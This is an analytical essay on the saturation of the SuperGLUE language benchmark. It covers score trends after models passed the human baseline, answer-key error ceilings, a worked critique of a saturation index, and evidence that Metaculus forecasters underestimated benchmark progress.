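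Models passed the SuperGLUE human baseline at nearly the same time as the benchmark saturated, because the human estimate of 89.8 happened to be close to where scores levelled off. If the estimate had been 85, T5 would have passed it in October 2019, while scores still had several points to rise. No model would have passed an estimate of 95 by late 2022, even though the benchmark would have been just as saturated.

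### The slow rise after January 2021

Samuel Bowman told VentureBeat in January 2021 that there was no reason to believe SuperGLUE could detect further progress in language processing, "at least beyond a small remaining margin". He credited the models' success to real innovations, including learning from unlabelled text. He also noted that the tasks had been among the hardest freely available two years earlier.

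The record then rose slowly. Microsoft regained the top of the leaderboard with a newer model, T-NLRv5, and reported that it matched similar models while using half the parameters and half the computation. By 8 October 2022 the best score was 91.3, held by Vega v2, a model from a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com. The team's report, *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (2022), describes an attempt to get more out of the training data instead of simply enlarging the model.

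The best SuperGLUE score rose 18.4 points, from 71.5 to 89.9, in the 20 months before it passed the human baseline, but only 1.4 points in the 21 months after. Gains naturally shrink as scores approach 100, so the share of remaining errors eliminated is a fairer comparison. Models eliminated about 65% in the first period and 14% in the second, which is still a sharp slowdown.

Other benchmarks were saturating too. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* describes how the 2023 AI Index compared each year's best score with the previous year's on a range of tests, including SuperGLUE, and found that most scores had barely improved.

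Some of the slowdown may reflect developers' loss of interest in the benchmark. A leaderboard includes only the results that teams submit, and developers were turning to models that needed no fine-tuning. The record of 91.3 is therefore a lower bound on what the models of late 2022 could have scored.

### A ceiling below 100

Errors in the official answers can also stop scores from rising. Suppose that a share *e* of the answers to a set of yes/no questions is wrong, at random, and that a model knows the true answer with probability *a*. Its expected score is

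score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95. The errors also shrink the measured differences between models, so a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.8.

This assumes that the errors are unpredictable, but a model that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the answers can predict some of them and score above the apparent ceiling.

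Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives a more general version of the argument. Every task has a "reliability ceiling",

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. A larger model can't exceed the ceiling, because it still receives only the input. *R*\* differs from accuracy. For evenly balanced yes/no questions with 5% random errors, a perfect reader scores 95%, but *R*\* is only 0.71.

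Majumdar splits the shortfall from 1 into uncertainty that more information could remove and disagreement that it could not. Word-in-Context probably has both. Showing readers the dictionary's list of senses would settle some items, but others depend on where one sense ends and the next begins.

Nobody has measured the ceiling for SuperGLUE as a whole. But in January 2021, MultiRC and Word-in-Context accounted for 60% of the gap between the DeBERTa ensemble and a perfect score, and Declerck and colleagues found doubtful official answers in both tasks. The 8.7 points between Vega v2 and 100 may therefore have left much less room for improvement than it seemed.

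### Calculating a saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard with the gap that chance could produce. They write the scores as fractions, *s*₁ and *s*₅, and estimate the standard error of the gap from the number of test items, *n*:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*^*α*]

The saturation index is then

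*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.9 or more "very high" saturation and anything below 0.01 "very low".

In ordinary statistics *α* would be 1. Akhtar and colleagues set it to 0.5, which replaces the number of items with its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

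SuperGLUE is one of the 60 benchmarks they studied, but not one of their five worked examples. Its top five scores on 8 October 2022 were 91.3, 91.2, 90.9, 90.6 and 90.4, and the test sets that Wang and colleagues list total 17,641 items. The table shows the formula's results for these figures.

| *α* | Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error | Saturation index |
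|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.8 | 0.02 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 (default) | 133 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 17,641 | 0.31 | 2.9 | 0.0002 |

The same 0.9-point gap therefore counts as very high saturation or almost none, depending on how many questions are counted. The default treats SuperGLUE as a test of 133 questions, so 0.9 points is about one question. With the full count, it is about 159 questions, which is hard to attribute to luck. The probable misprint in the size of RTE makes little difference, since the default index is 0.93 with 3,000 items instead of 300.

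Neither setting suits SuperGLUE, because the formula assumes that every item counts equally. In SuperGLUE's macro-average, each task's uncertainty counts equally instead:

SE² = (1/64) × the sum over the eight tasks of *s*(1 − *s*) / *n*

The DeBERTa ensemble's task scores from January 2021 can substitute for the 2022 models' scores. They give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the gap between two models, and an index of 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the size of RTE. The 146-item Winograd task contributes about a third of the variance, while the 10,000-item ReCoRD task contributes less than 1%.

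An index this low would put SuperGLUE in the "low" saturation group. Yet the gap between first and fifth is only 1.7 to 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that Akhtar and colleagues require to call two models different at the 95% level. Their yes-or-no test and their index conflict here because the index falls steeply as the gap grows, reaching 0.02 at the 95% threshold.

These calculations also treat the models' mistakes as independent. But all models answer the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones, which makes the gap between them less uncertain. The best model of October 2022 may well have been better than the fifth, but neighbouring models were 0.1 to 0.3 points apart, so ranking them was close to guesswork. SuperGLUE had lost most of its use for ranking the best systems, though the default figure of 0.94 overstates the evidence for this.

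The index can't measure how far the leading model is from the highest achievable score, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for it. They call it stagnation when the top models cluster together but could still improve, and they concede that this is often hard to tell from saturation. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, had an index of 0.99 although its top scores were only around 79%. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a benchmark that stagnated until better model designs appeared.

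### What predicts saturation

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high or very high saturation. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Widely cited benchmarks were also more saturated, but that link mostly disappeared after the researchers accounted for age.

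The result for size is partly built into the method, because the formula includes the number of items. If two benchmarks have identical scores, the larger one gets a lower index. Changing *α* from 0.5 to 1 leaves the ranking much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five groups. Most move to a neighbouring group, but SuperGLUE drops from the highest group to the lowest.

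Across the 60 benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied, neither keeping the test answers private nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a visible difference to saturation. SuperGLUE's history is consistent with the first finding, since its scores levelled off even though it hid its answers and limited submissions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Benchmarks curated by experts seemed to last longer, but that comparison is also uncertain because they list data curation among the factors confounded with a benchmark's age.

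### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks?

Prieto looked for a general bias in forecasts from the Metaculus tournament that included the June 2021 SuperGLUE question. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. For each of these, Prieto worked out where the result fell in Metaculus's final forecast distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the distribution. The 69 results were consistent with this.

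Although the forecasts were balanced overall, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that error. Of the 32 benchmark questions, 16 resolved in the top quarter of the forecast distribution and five in the bottom quarter, while an unbiased forecaster should expect eight in each.

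Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. The worst was for the performance per dollar of the best graphics chip in January 2022, where the median forecast was 69 points and the actual figure was 23. Prieto blames a price surge caused by supply problems and cryptocurrency mining. Prieto also doubts that the tournament's supercomputer questions are very informative about AI, since those machines mostly run numerical simulations.

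The benchmark result is more relevant, but its 32 questions covered only 13 benchmarks and indices. All except SuperGLUE appeared two or three times with different dates, so one unexpected paper could produce several underestimates. Prieto found no bias in an earlier set of 34 Metaculus questions from 2019 and 2020, and cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which gave weak evidence that forecasters had expected too much.

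These questions are moderate evidence that Metaculus forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, but weak evidence of a lasting tendency to do so. The last one resolved in February 2023, before GPT-4, so they don't show how well forecasters have predicted progress since then.

### Which lessons hold up

The long pause before DeBERTa suggests that forecasters should not infer much from a period without a new record. Several of Prieto's cases support this. In early 2021, forecasters expected almost no change in the record on COCO, a test of finding objects in images. About a month after the question closed, a new paper raised the record, and the final figure was 58.7 instead of the expected 57.4. On an index of image classification, early forecasts were close to the right answer, but forecasters lowered them as months passed without news.

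Forecasters who always expected a breakthrough would have been wrong about some other benchmarks, where the records stayed flat. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, was 90.94 in both June 2021 and February 2023, though forecasters had expected it to reach 91.85. The record on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, stayed at 87.8 over the same period, against a forecast of 91.6.

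When a benchmark record stops moving, it helps to ask why. In autumn 2020, T5 still trailed people on five SuperGLUE tasks, so there was room for improvement. Microsoft had published DeBERTa's method but had not yet entered the larger version. Both facts suggested a pause in submissions more than a ceiling on performance. A forecaster who noticed them could still have been months off, because neither indicated when the next entry would come.

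For this reason, a target just above the current record mostly tests forecasters on the timing of submissions. A small gap can sometimes test whether models can improve at all, as on SQuAD 2.0, where the expected gain of less than one point never came. But SuperGLUE's last half point was a weak test of foresight. A better test would have been to ask in May 2019, with the record at 71.5, when models would reach 89.8.

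Passing the threshold also showed little about models' broader abilities. A model scoring 89.9 is not meaningfully different from one scoring 89.7, and most of the evidence of progress came from the preceding 18-point climb. An average can also hide tasks on which models still trail people. Models passed the human average on GLUE by July 2019, but Microsoft reports that they matched people on the last two GLUE tasks, MNLI and RTE, only with T-NLRv5, more than a year and a half later.

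Forecasters also can't easily use the speed of one benchmark's saturation to predict another's. On SuperGLUE, the best BERT baseline started only 18 points below the human baseline. Models started much lower on MATH, a set of competition problems. Akhtar and colleagues list a best score of 6.9 when it came out in March 2021, and 99.2 for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, on a 500-problem version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions released in November 2023, the best score rose from 38.8 to 87.7 in about two years. A forecaster who extrapolated from SuperGLUE's 18 points in 20 months would have underestimated the gains on both tests.
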